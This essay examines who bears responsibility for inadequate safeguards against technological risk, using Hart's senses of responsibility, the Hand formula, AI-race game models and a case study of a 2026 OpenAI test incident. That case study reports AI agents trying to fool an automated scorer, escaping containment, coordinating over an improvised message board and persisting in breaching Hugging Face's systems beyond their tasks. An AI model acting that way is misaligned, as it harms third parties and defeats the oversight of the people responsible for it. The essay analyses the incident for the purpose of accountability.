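# Who is responsible when safeguards against technological risk are inadequate: developers, governments or the public

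## The two accounts and what "responsible" means in each

Ethics, law and political science all study responsibility for technological risk, or who must answer when a dangerous technology harms people, or threatens to, because its safeguards were inadequate. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm, such as a technical control inside a product, an inspection or a law. Courts and inquiries have faced the question over nuclear power, tobacco and oil, and biologists faced it in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 2025 and 2026 the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time.

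The basic facts of that case are largely undisputed. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the main AI companies, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece, compares that warning with what followed. Twelve frontier AI companies published voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, without public input, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to regulate lightly and to override state AI safety laws with federal law.

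People who agree on all of this still disagree about who is to blame for inadequate safeguards. Some blame the developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that design, train or build the technology. Others blame the public, meaning people in their role as citizens, who can vote and organise and who can be harmed by the technology.

### The case against the developers

Developers created the hazard, and they knew more about it than outsiders did because they ran the tests and saw the results first. Critics add that developers cut back on safety work to keep up with rivals and explained the danger badly to the people it would affect.

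The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* objects that a few companies have the power to choose which risks everyone else runs. It claims that no other industry may judge for itself whether its products are safe to release. That is too sweeping, because the makers of most household goods do much the same. But few of those makers warn that their products could cause human extinction, and the warning gives this account its force, because a company that has issued it cannot plead ignorance. Galbraith (2026), in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, asks whether firms that announce the risk of their own models should also have to deal with it, and the natural answer is yes. *Globalni nadzor nad umetno inteligenco potrebujemo takoj* ("We need global oversight of artificial intelligence now"), an opinion piece in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, makes the sharper charge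 that the executives who call for a halt are also hurrying to build stronger systems.

The charge that developers both publicised the danger and kept quiet about it is hard to sustain unless it means that they warned in terms nobody could act on. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that much of what people in AI safety have told outsiders centres on catastrophe and loss of control. A citizen who hears that AI might kill everyone still does not know which test a company skipped, or which law would have required it.

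### The case against the public

In a democracy, citizens hold the final authority. They elect the legislators, and as customers they pay for the products. If safeguards stayed weak for years while the warnings were widely reported, then citizens tolerated them.

Few people argue this at length in print. A Boston University student columnist comes close in The Daily Free Press' *Apathy, accountability and misunderstanding in AI governance*, written before the 2024 presidential election. The columnist argues that American voters and legislators bear "both the privilege and the responsibility" of setting standards for AI, because so much of the leading research happens in their country. When voters are apathetic, the columnist says, corporations set the standards through their own usage policies. The column also criticises OpenAI for drifting from its founding mission, so it does not absolve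 developers.

The strongest version of this argument rests on the authority to forbid something and has little to do with who caused the harm. Anyone who knows about something and has the power to forbid it, but does not, has to some extent accepted it. But "the public" is made up of many people who acted differently. One person may have written to her senator every month, while her neighbour never thought about the issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the general difficulty of holding a group responsible for harm that only a few members directly caused without being unjust to the rest.

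### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in her encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety, a duty that came with his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. He said the winter storms were responsible, which is also a claim about cause and shows that a cause need not be a person. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to answer for them. A court held him responsible, meaning liable, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

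Johnson adds another sense of responsibility, blame, which draws on Hart's senses. A person is blameworthy when she had the capacity to understand and control her behaviour and caused the harm by doing something she was not supposed to do. A company can be liable without being blameworthy, because under strict liability it pays for a defect in its product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

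Cause, blame and liability concern something that has already happened, whereas the captain's role gave him a duty to keep his passengers safe before anything went wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes retrospective responsibility, the judging of past actions, from prospective responsibility, such as the duties of a role. Prospective responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm, whether or not one is to blame for it.

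Here is what each sense comes to when someone applies it to the two parties.

| Sense | Developers | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | They built the system and released it | They bought it and elected those who left it unregulated, so their contribution runs through other people's decisions |
| Role | The duties of anyone who makes a hazardous product | The duties of a citizen, if citizenship carries duties of this kind |
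| Blame | Depends on whether they could have acted otherwise and knew enough | Depends on the same two things, citizen by citizen |
| Liability | A court can make a company pay | No court fines an electorate, though taxpayers and victims may end up paying |
| Forward-looking duty | To repair what they control | To press for better rules, even if the old ones were not their fault |

Each side tends to slide from one row to another. People go from "the developers built it", a true claim about cause, to "the developers are to blame", which needs further argument. They also go from "citizens ought to press for better safeguards", a claim about the future, to "citizens are to blame that there were none". Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, points out that when we say a living person *was* responsible for something, we are naming a cause, and when we say he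 *is* responsible, we are holding him liable. Inquiry reports mostly use the past tense, so a careless reader can easily mistake a finding of cause for a judgment of blame.

The second account needs the most further argument in the role row. By "role", Hart meant a distinctive place in a social organisation, with duties that need care over a long period. Company managers plainly have such roles. Boxer would extend the idea to every normal adult, but she makes each of us responsible for our own actions and character. A duty to watch over an industry needs a separate argument, and theories of civic duty differ on whether we have one.

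### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires that a person be able to grasp what bears on her action and to direct her behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. Hart preferred to state them as excuses. In his *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, someone escapes punishment for a serious crime if, for instance, he was unconscious at the time or mistaken about what his movements would cause.

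Johnson gives one example of a person who lacks control and one of a person who lacks knowledge. In the first, a driver causes a crash by running through a stop sign while having a heart attack. She had no control, and we do not blame her. In the second, someone causes an explosion by pressing a button without knowing that it sets off a bomb.

Helplessness and ignorance do not always excuse a party. Johnson also describes a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, and a burglar walks in. The guard did not know the door was open, but he is still to blame because finding out was his job and he was able to do it. Responsibility therefore always depends on both what a party knew and what it should have known, given its position.

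Developers and citizens both excuse themselves by saying they lacked control or knowledge. Developers say that competitors would not have waited, and sometimes that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. Citizens say that one vote changes nothing and that nobody told them. It would be odd to accept lack of control as an excuse from a large company but not from a single voter, who has far less of it, or to judge a citizen as if they had an engineer's knowledge.

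### Many hands

Even with the senses of "responsible" and the excuses sorted out, there may be too many people to judge. A frontier model comes from researchers, managers who set the release date and investors who wanted it sooner. If a rule is missing, officials did not write it, legislators did not ask for it, and millions of people voted for those legislators. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole body, both distort the idea of responsibility.

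In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) remarks that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the search for others who may be responsible then stops. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", and Thompson complains that nobody reading this could tell which office to redesign.

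He proposes describing the outcome more narrowly. We may be unable to say who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but we may well be able to say who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. He also narrows the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would neglect a particular procedure, because any competent official knows that such things happen and prepares for them.

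Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that conclusions like Thompson's about joint action are drawn too quickly. They distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Inadequate safeguards look much more like fragmented responsibility than a void, since a company may be responsible for a test it did not run and a legislature for a law it did not pass. Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of what they did. He would respond by naming overseers in advance, so that next time it is clear who had the duty.

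### Organised irresponsibility

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck described a worse case. In Thompson's account, the contributors to a harm are hard to trace, but in Beck's they can be visible and each following its own rules. Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* calls large modern threats a "coproduction" of science, business and politics, in which each has its own area of competence and none has to answer for what they make together. He called this organised irresponsibility. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, dates his use of the idea to 1988 and finds the phrase in a 1951 work by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. She adds that prosecution becomes nearly impossible when nobody can trace the damage to a single agent.

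An AI accident could happen even if everyone involved followed the rules. A developer might comply with a safety framework it wrote for itself, while an agency stays within a mandate that does not mention AI. A legislator might defer to industry standards because the technology is complicated, and a citizen might vote based on food prices.

Beck's idea describes such a system well, but it is a poor defence for anyone in it, because people made the rules too. The law can also sometimes identify who is responsible. Galantino discusses the fatal accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in 2007, where the trial established serious individual responsibility. She worries that once a court has found individuals responsible, everyone else stops looking at the organisation that made the accident likely. A judge has to consider both the individuals and the organisation.

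### Accountability, and the party both accounts leave out

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability in terms an inquiry can check, as a relation between an actor and a forum, a person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible, and they may be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is merely passing on information. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability, because publishing a document does not put it before anyone with the standing to question it.

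By this measure, a voluntary safety framework on a company's website falls short, and reporting laws can too. The Progressive's piece criticizes California for requiring companies to report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days when no government body has the power to do anything about it. The piece also mentions penalties for violating the state's AI safety law, so a company may face consequences for breaking the rules but not for a catastrophe it reports.

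Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, allows that the public can be the forum for public managers. But citizens cannot summon a chief executive, and the consequence they control, the vote, falls on politicians. Government can question developers and must answer to the public, yet both accounts tend to skip it. Its role-responsibility is also the easiest of the three to establish, since public offices come with duties. The Rainey Center, a think tank, says in its article *The Algorithm and the Republic* that those who govern owe a duty of care to the governed, and that on AI they have the tools but have not decided to use them.

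The American government has obstructed safeguards as well as neglected them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration issued an order to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), most Americans were worried and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation, while the president maintained that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If these reports are right, neither account is adequate for the United States in 2026, because the public had not simply tolerated the situation and developers were not the only ones obstructing rules. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British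 research body that favours firmer rules, describes much the same pattern in Britain and the European Union.

In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) blames the industry for the state of the government and reports that more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked to gut Colorado's AI law. Defenders of the other account can reply that voters chose this president and this Congress. Both arguments may be partly right, and we need evidence about particular decisions to determine how far each one holds.

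### The order of questions

The order in which a judge considers these matters affects the result, because a judge who starts with blame will find causes to fit it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who puts establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility first, standards of conduct second and sanctions last. A case of inadequate safeguards could be judged in the same order.

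1. Which safeguard failed or was missing, described as narrowly as the evidence allows, and who controlled it?
2. What duty did that party have, by law or by its position?
3. Could it have acted otherwise? This is where the developers' plea about competitors belongs, and the citizen's plea about a single vote.
4. What did it know, what should it have known, and what had the others told it?
5. Which officials could have required the safeguard, what did they do, and who could hold them to account?
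6. How much of the blame belongs to each party, and how much of the harm is left over?
7. Who should pay, and who must now put the safeguard right? These come last because neither has to follow the blame: a company can owe compensation without fault, and the party best able to prevent the next accident may have had no part in this one.

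## Finding which safeguard failed and who controlled it

### Deciding whether a safeguard was inadequate

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident nevertheless describes the test environment as secure and attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Critics of regulation often argue more generally that serious harm is too unlikely to justify the cost of preventing it. A single accident does not refute either claim, because chance partly determines whether a company has an accident, however careful or reckless it is.

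American negligence law has a simple test for such disputes, called the Hand formula. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault when it broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B), in this case keeping a man on the barge, with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). The owner had a duty to take the precaution if B was less than P times L.

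Suppose a $2 million containment system would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would do $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the system costs, so a developer who went without it was negligent. But this verdict depends heavily on the probability of the accident.

| P | P × L | Did the developer owe the $2 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
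| 0.1% | $0.5 million | No |
| 0.4% | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $5 million | Yes |
| 10% | $50 million | Yes, 25 times over |

Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 0.1% can reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct, and a new technology may have no accident record to show who is right.

Whether a developer owes a precaution can also depend on whether P is measured for one test run or for many. If the chance of an accident is 0.1% in each run, a $2 million containment system looks too expensive for any single run. But the system lasts, and over twenty runs the chance of at least one accident is about 2%, for an expected loss of about $10 million. The calculation should also reflect how much the precaution reduces the risk, since few precautions remove it entirely. One that cut the risk from 1% to 0.7% would save only $1.5 million, so the developer would not owe it at a price of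 $2 million.

P is the chance of an accident without the precaution, so a good safety record with the precaution in place is weak evidence that P is low. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, reports that the United States had dozens of aircraft hijackings a year until mandatory screening began in 1973, and almost none afterwards. The record since 1973 is not a good argument against screening, because it reflects the success of screening.

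For the worst harms, estimates of P, the probability of harm, differ by orders of magnitude. Galbraith quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Galbraith is sceptical of such forecasts, partly because they can attract investors. But critics who dismiss the danger as marketing also give developers a defence, since a small P excuses them from expensive precautions. And if L, the loss, is the death of everyone, almost any P justifies almost any expense, so the formula can't be used to determine which precautions a company owed. It works better for narrower harms, such as damage to another company's systems during a test.

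A judge who cannot estimate P can still work out the break-even point and ask whether the developer had good reason to believe the risk was below it. In the example above, the judge only has to decide whether P was above or below 0.4%. Hilbert points out that courts have always managed without precise probabilities, by asking how much a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm. Radiation compensation programs, for example, pay a claimant if it is at least as likely as not that the exposure caused the harm. He suggests that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume a defect and require the company to prove that it took adequate care. Some careful companies would have to pay because they could not prove their care. This still seems the better way to err, because the company ran the tests and holds the records.

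Evidence about B is often easier to find, because rivals may already have taken the precaution. Hilbert cites safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation that range from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These scores come from one set of tests, but a company whose model scores near zero will struggle to argue that nobody could have done better at a bearable cost.

### Five layers of human choice

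Once a judge has identified a precaution that someone should have taken, the next step is to find out who could have taken it. Hilbert starts from how engineers build these systems. Machine learning always begins with an objective that a person has chosen, such as predicting the next word of a text, and people keep making choices until the system is in use. He sorts these choices into five layers.

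| Layer | What people decide | Whom Hilbert places there |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve | Investors and the developer |
| Training | The data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour | The developer |
| Deployment | Its purpose, audience, instructions and guardrails | The company that provides or deploys it |
| User instruction | What to ask of it, including deliberate misuse | The user |
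| Care after release | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

At each layer, he would ask whether the conduct can be attributed to the party involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that party therefore bears.

The framework deals well with the excuse that nobody can predict what an AI model will do. Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of the die decides what to put on the sides and how to weight them, even without knowing which side will come up. Similarly, a developer chooses the process that makes some outputs likely, without choosing each output. A court can therefore examine the developer's choices without first deciding whether the AI is conscious or "meant" anything.

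California has written a similar idea into law. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law does not create strict liability.

Proving responsibility is harder. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center expects agents to divide their work among thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. He and two colleagues would classify systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs with owners from wolves. AIhub, a website about AI research, uses the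 term "accountability vacuum" for a situation in which AI systems can do more than anyone can trace or remedy. Hilbert admits that it is hard to divide responsibility among several suppliers or to prove fault inside an opaque model, that some harms appear only after release, and that lawsuits take years. He has shown that there is always a human choice somewhere in the chain, but an inquiry may still be unable to find it.

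His emphasis on intention is also a little misleading. Many safeguards fail through unintended omissions or errors, such as misreading an alarm. Responsibility in such cases depends on what a party knew or should have known, which Hilbert also uses to grade culpability. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, follows the business ethicist Daryl Koehn in tempering the blame when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The company still has to repair the damage quickly, compensate people fairly and tell them what happened.

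Hilbert's table does not include regulators or citizens. He discusses government mainly as a remedy, and notes that the official testing institutes in the United States and Britain can evaluate a model but cannot set conditions for its release or order a recall. A judge who uses the table to compare developers with the public has to add the missing parties. Hilbert discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, although the table does not depend on who wins them.

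### The Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had improvised a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool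 the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the company's live systems.

At the objective layer, the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, a passing score. ExploitGym's creators had not meant to include impossible tasks, and METR notes that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Both the creators and OpenAI could have screened the tasks. OpenAI's investigation traced a similar pattern back to 8 May, when an agent in training received a task it could not complete and tried to get around its restrictions. That does not prove that anyone at the company noticed it that day.

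Only OpenAI could have intervened in training. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI reports that its agents accidentally had access to a message board and the internet during part of their training. This may have taught them to look for both, but nobody outside the company has established this, because METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

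OpenAI had not released the research model, so the nearest equivalent of deployment is the way it set up the test. It had a good reason to disable some safeguards, since a company cannot measure how dangerous a model is if filters stop the model from trying. But disabling them made containment much more important. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That counts against the company, because it means OpenAI had a way to notice the attack and did not use it in the test. A monitor that only raises an alarm need not distort the measurement. OpenAI now plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more closely.

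Previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems also helped cause the breach, but neither company was running the test or could have stopped it.

OpenAI's own staff launched the runs, so there was no outside user to blame. The first four layers, which Hilbert often divides among several companies and their customers, belonged almost entirely to OpenAI in this case.

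The case against OpenAI is strongest at the last layer, which in a test means monitoring the runs and responding to problems. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the ExploitGym test and its improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, and the dates in OpenAI's own report support that conclusion.

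The Hand formula helps to separate these decisions. On 27 June, stopping would have delayed a test, and the responders knew only of strange activity inside OpenAI's own network. But B is the burden of stopping at every similar alert, including false alarms, and OpenAI has not shown how many there were. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then agents had seized control of part of the company's infrastructure, which should have raised the estimate of P, the probability of harm. Fixing the known flaws was sensible, but the agents' persistence was also a warning, and it remained when the tests restarted. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication, and that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

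People at OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but they had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. McCabe therefore gives a common but incomplete description of such incidents in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, writing that AI models hacked companies and government websites "all without the knowledge of their creators".

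Most of what anyone knows about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI but did not examine how it had responded or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI's admissions are credible because they damage the company, but it chose which ones to make.

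The public could not have acted at any of the five layers. Citizens did not choose the test or see the alerts. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Citizens could have made a difference only much earlier, by pressing legislators to require outside inspection of tests like this one. Even if they had a duty to do so, they did not control a safeguard they had no way of knowing existed.

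### What the Kemeny Commission found at Three Mile Island

The inquiry could easily end with the on-call staff of 27 June. The commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced the same temptation with the plant's operators. Equipment failed on 28 March, and the operators misunderstood the plant's condition and made matters much worse. President Carter appointed twelve commissioners, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to find out why.

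The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* concludes that inappropriate action by the operators was the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. The commissioners attributed this action to deficient training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and organisations that had failed to learn from earlier incidents. They held the utility, its equipment suppliers and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for these shortcomings, and concluded that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

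On its own, that phrase could excuse everybody, much as Thompson complained that the commission on the September 11 attacks had. The details of who did what prevent this. The utility was legally responsible for decisions from plant design to operator training, but the Kemeny Commission found that some utilities relied heavily on their suppliers and the regulator for expertise. The control room seems to have been a compromise among the utility, its parent company, the architect-engineer and the supplier of the reactor's steam system, and the regulator paid it very little attention. An inquiry can use findings like these because they show which organisation had to change which practice.

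Responsibility for the accident at Three Mile Island extended beyond the control room to public officials at the regulator, who had both the information and the authority to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* reports that the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

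Before both the July 2026 incident and Three Mile Island, the organisation involved had not made good use of lessons from earlier trouble, which matters for blame. But several organisations shared control of the plant's design and training, whereas OpenAI controlled nearly everything about its test. It is therefore harder for OpenAI to argue that each party could reasonably have relied on another to deal with the problem.

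### Blaming the nearest human, or the machine

The commissioners avoided a mistake that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which people blame a human operator for the failure of a complex automated system that the operator had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

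The error is common because the operator's mistake is usually real and easy to see. It comes last in the chain of events, and we know when it happened and who made it, while a committee may have made the relevant decision about training or design years earlier. To avoid the error, a judge has to find out what the operator could do. For OpenAI's on-call staff, that means asking whether they had the authority to stop the run, what instructions they had for agents that behaved this way, and whether anyone had told them what happened in May. They deserve some of the blame if they ignored clear instructions. If nobody had prepared them for such a case, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the response system.

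A company can also create a crumple zone by insisting that a human made the final decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses an unresolved lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that the company kept using the tool to deny care despite knowing that 90% of the denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if they did, a court would want to know how often the reviewers disagreed with the tool and whether they had time to do so.

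People can make the opposite mistake and blame the machine. Killoran and Park note that social scientists have traditionally regarded this as scapegoating, which draws attention away from people and institutions. But Killoran and Park think such blame can also reveal something about what went wrong. Official language can encourage people to blame the machine. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and in July 2026 a United Nations panel described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who sets the objectives. Even with this definition, the panel named design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

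In the Hugging Face incident, people at OpenAI wrote the agents' instructions, launched the runs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents are especially easy to blame because METR describes them naming themselves, assigning work to one another and continuing the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

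## Testing the excuse that competitors would not wait

Developers often explain a missing safeguard by saying that safety takes time and that a company that takes the time will lose to rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Developers who make this excuse are claiming that they had limited control over the decision, and a judge can test that claim by asking what the company would have lost by waiting.

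### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 10. If both use safeguards or both skip them, they split the prize. If only one skips them, it is faster and takes the whole prize. Safeguards cost a firm 1, and each firm that skips them creates an accident risk that costs each firm 2 on average.

If both competitors use safeguards, each gets half the prize minus the cost of the safeguards, or 5 − 1 = 4. If both skip them, each gets half the prize but bears the risk created by both, which leaves 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. If only one skips them, it wins the whole prize and bears its own risk, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8. Its rival wins nothing, pays for safeguards and still bears that risk, which leaves 0 − 1 − 2 = −3.

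| Payoff to a firm | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses safeguards | 4 | −3 |
| Firm skips them | 8 | 1 |

A firm ends up 4 better off by skipping safeguards, whatever its rival does, so game theorists call skipping the dominant choice. Both firms therefore skip, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had kept their safeguards. The firm that skips gains 5 more of the prize and saves 1 on safeguards, but loses 2 to the extra risk it creates for itself. It ignores the 2 it inflicts on its rival, and the table leaves out everyone else who might be hurt.

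A fine above 4 makes using safeguards the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 5, for example, a firm that skips them earns 3 against a careful rival and loses 4 against a careless one. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to exceed 8. Both firms should want this rule, because once it works neither pays the fine and each earns 4 instead of 1.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

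Real companies choose how careful to be, and they may have more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

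A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, each team chooses complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

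Extra teams reduce safety in this case because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. More enmity also reduces safety. A higher μ makes the race safer, since skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
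|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (a value of 1), the winner's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

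However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others. All these percentages depend on made-up inputs, so they indicate whether the risk rises or falls but are not forecasts.

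For a judge, the most useful part of the model is enmity, because it describes what the teams want. A company that says it had to race because a rival's victory would be intolerable is partly describing its own preferences. The company may have good reasons for them, such as the rival being a dictatorship, but it has to give those reasons.

### What newer models change

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. It doesn't fit the two-firm game above very well, because in that game a firm that knew its rival would be careful would skip its own safeguards and take the prize.

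The two executives' statements make sense with different numbers. Suppose each firm loses 7 if the accident happens, and one careless firm is enough to cause it, so a second adds no further risk.

| Payoff to a firm | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses safeguards | 4 | −8 |
| Firm skips them | 3 | −2 |

Each firm now prefers to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or careless. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement to be careful, but each needs to be confident that the other will keep it.

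Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a model where two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. When the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop no later than when the rate of disaster reaches the rate at which further progress raises profits. If they find out too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may keep racing until the disaster happens.

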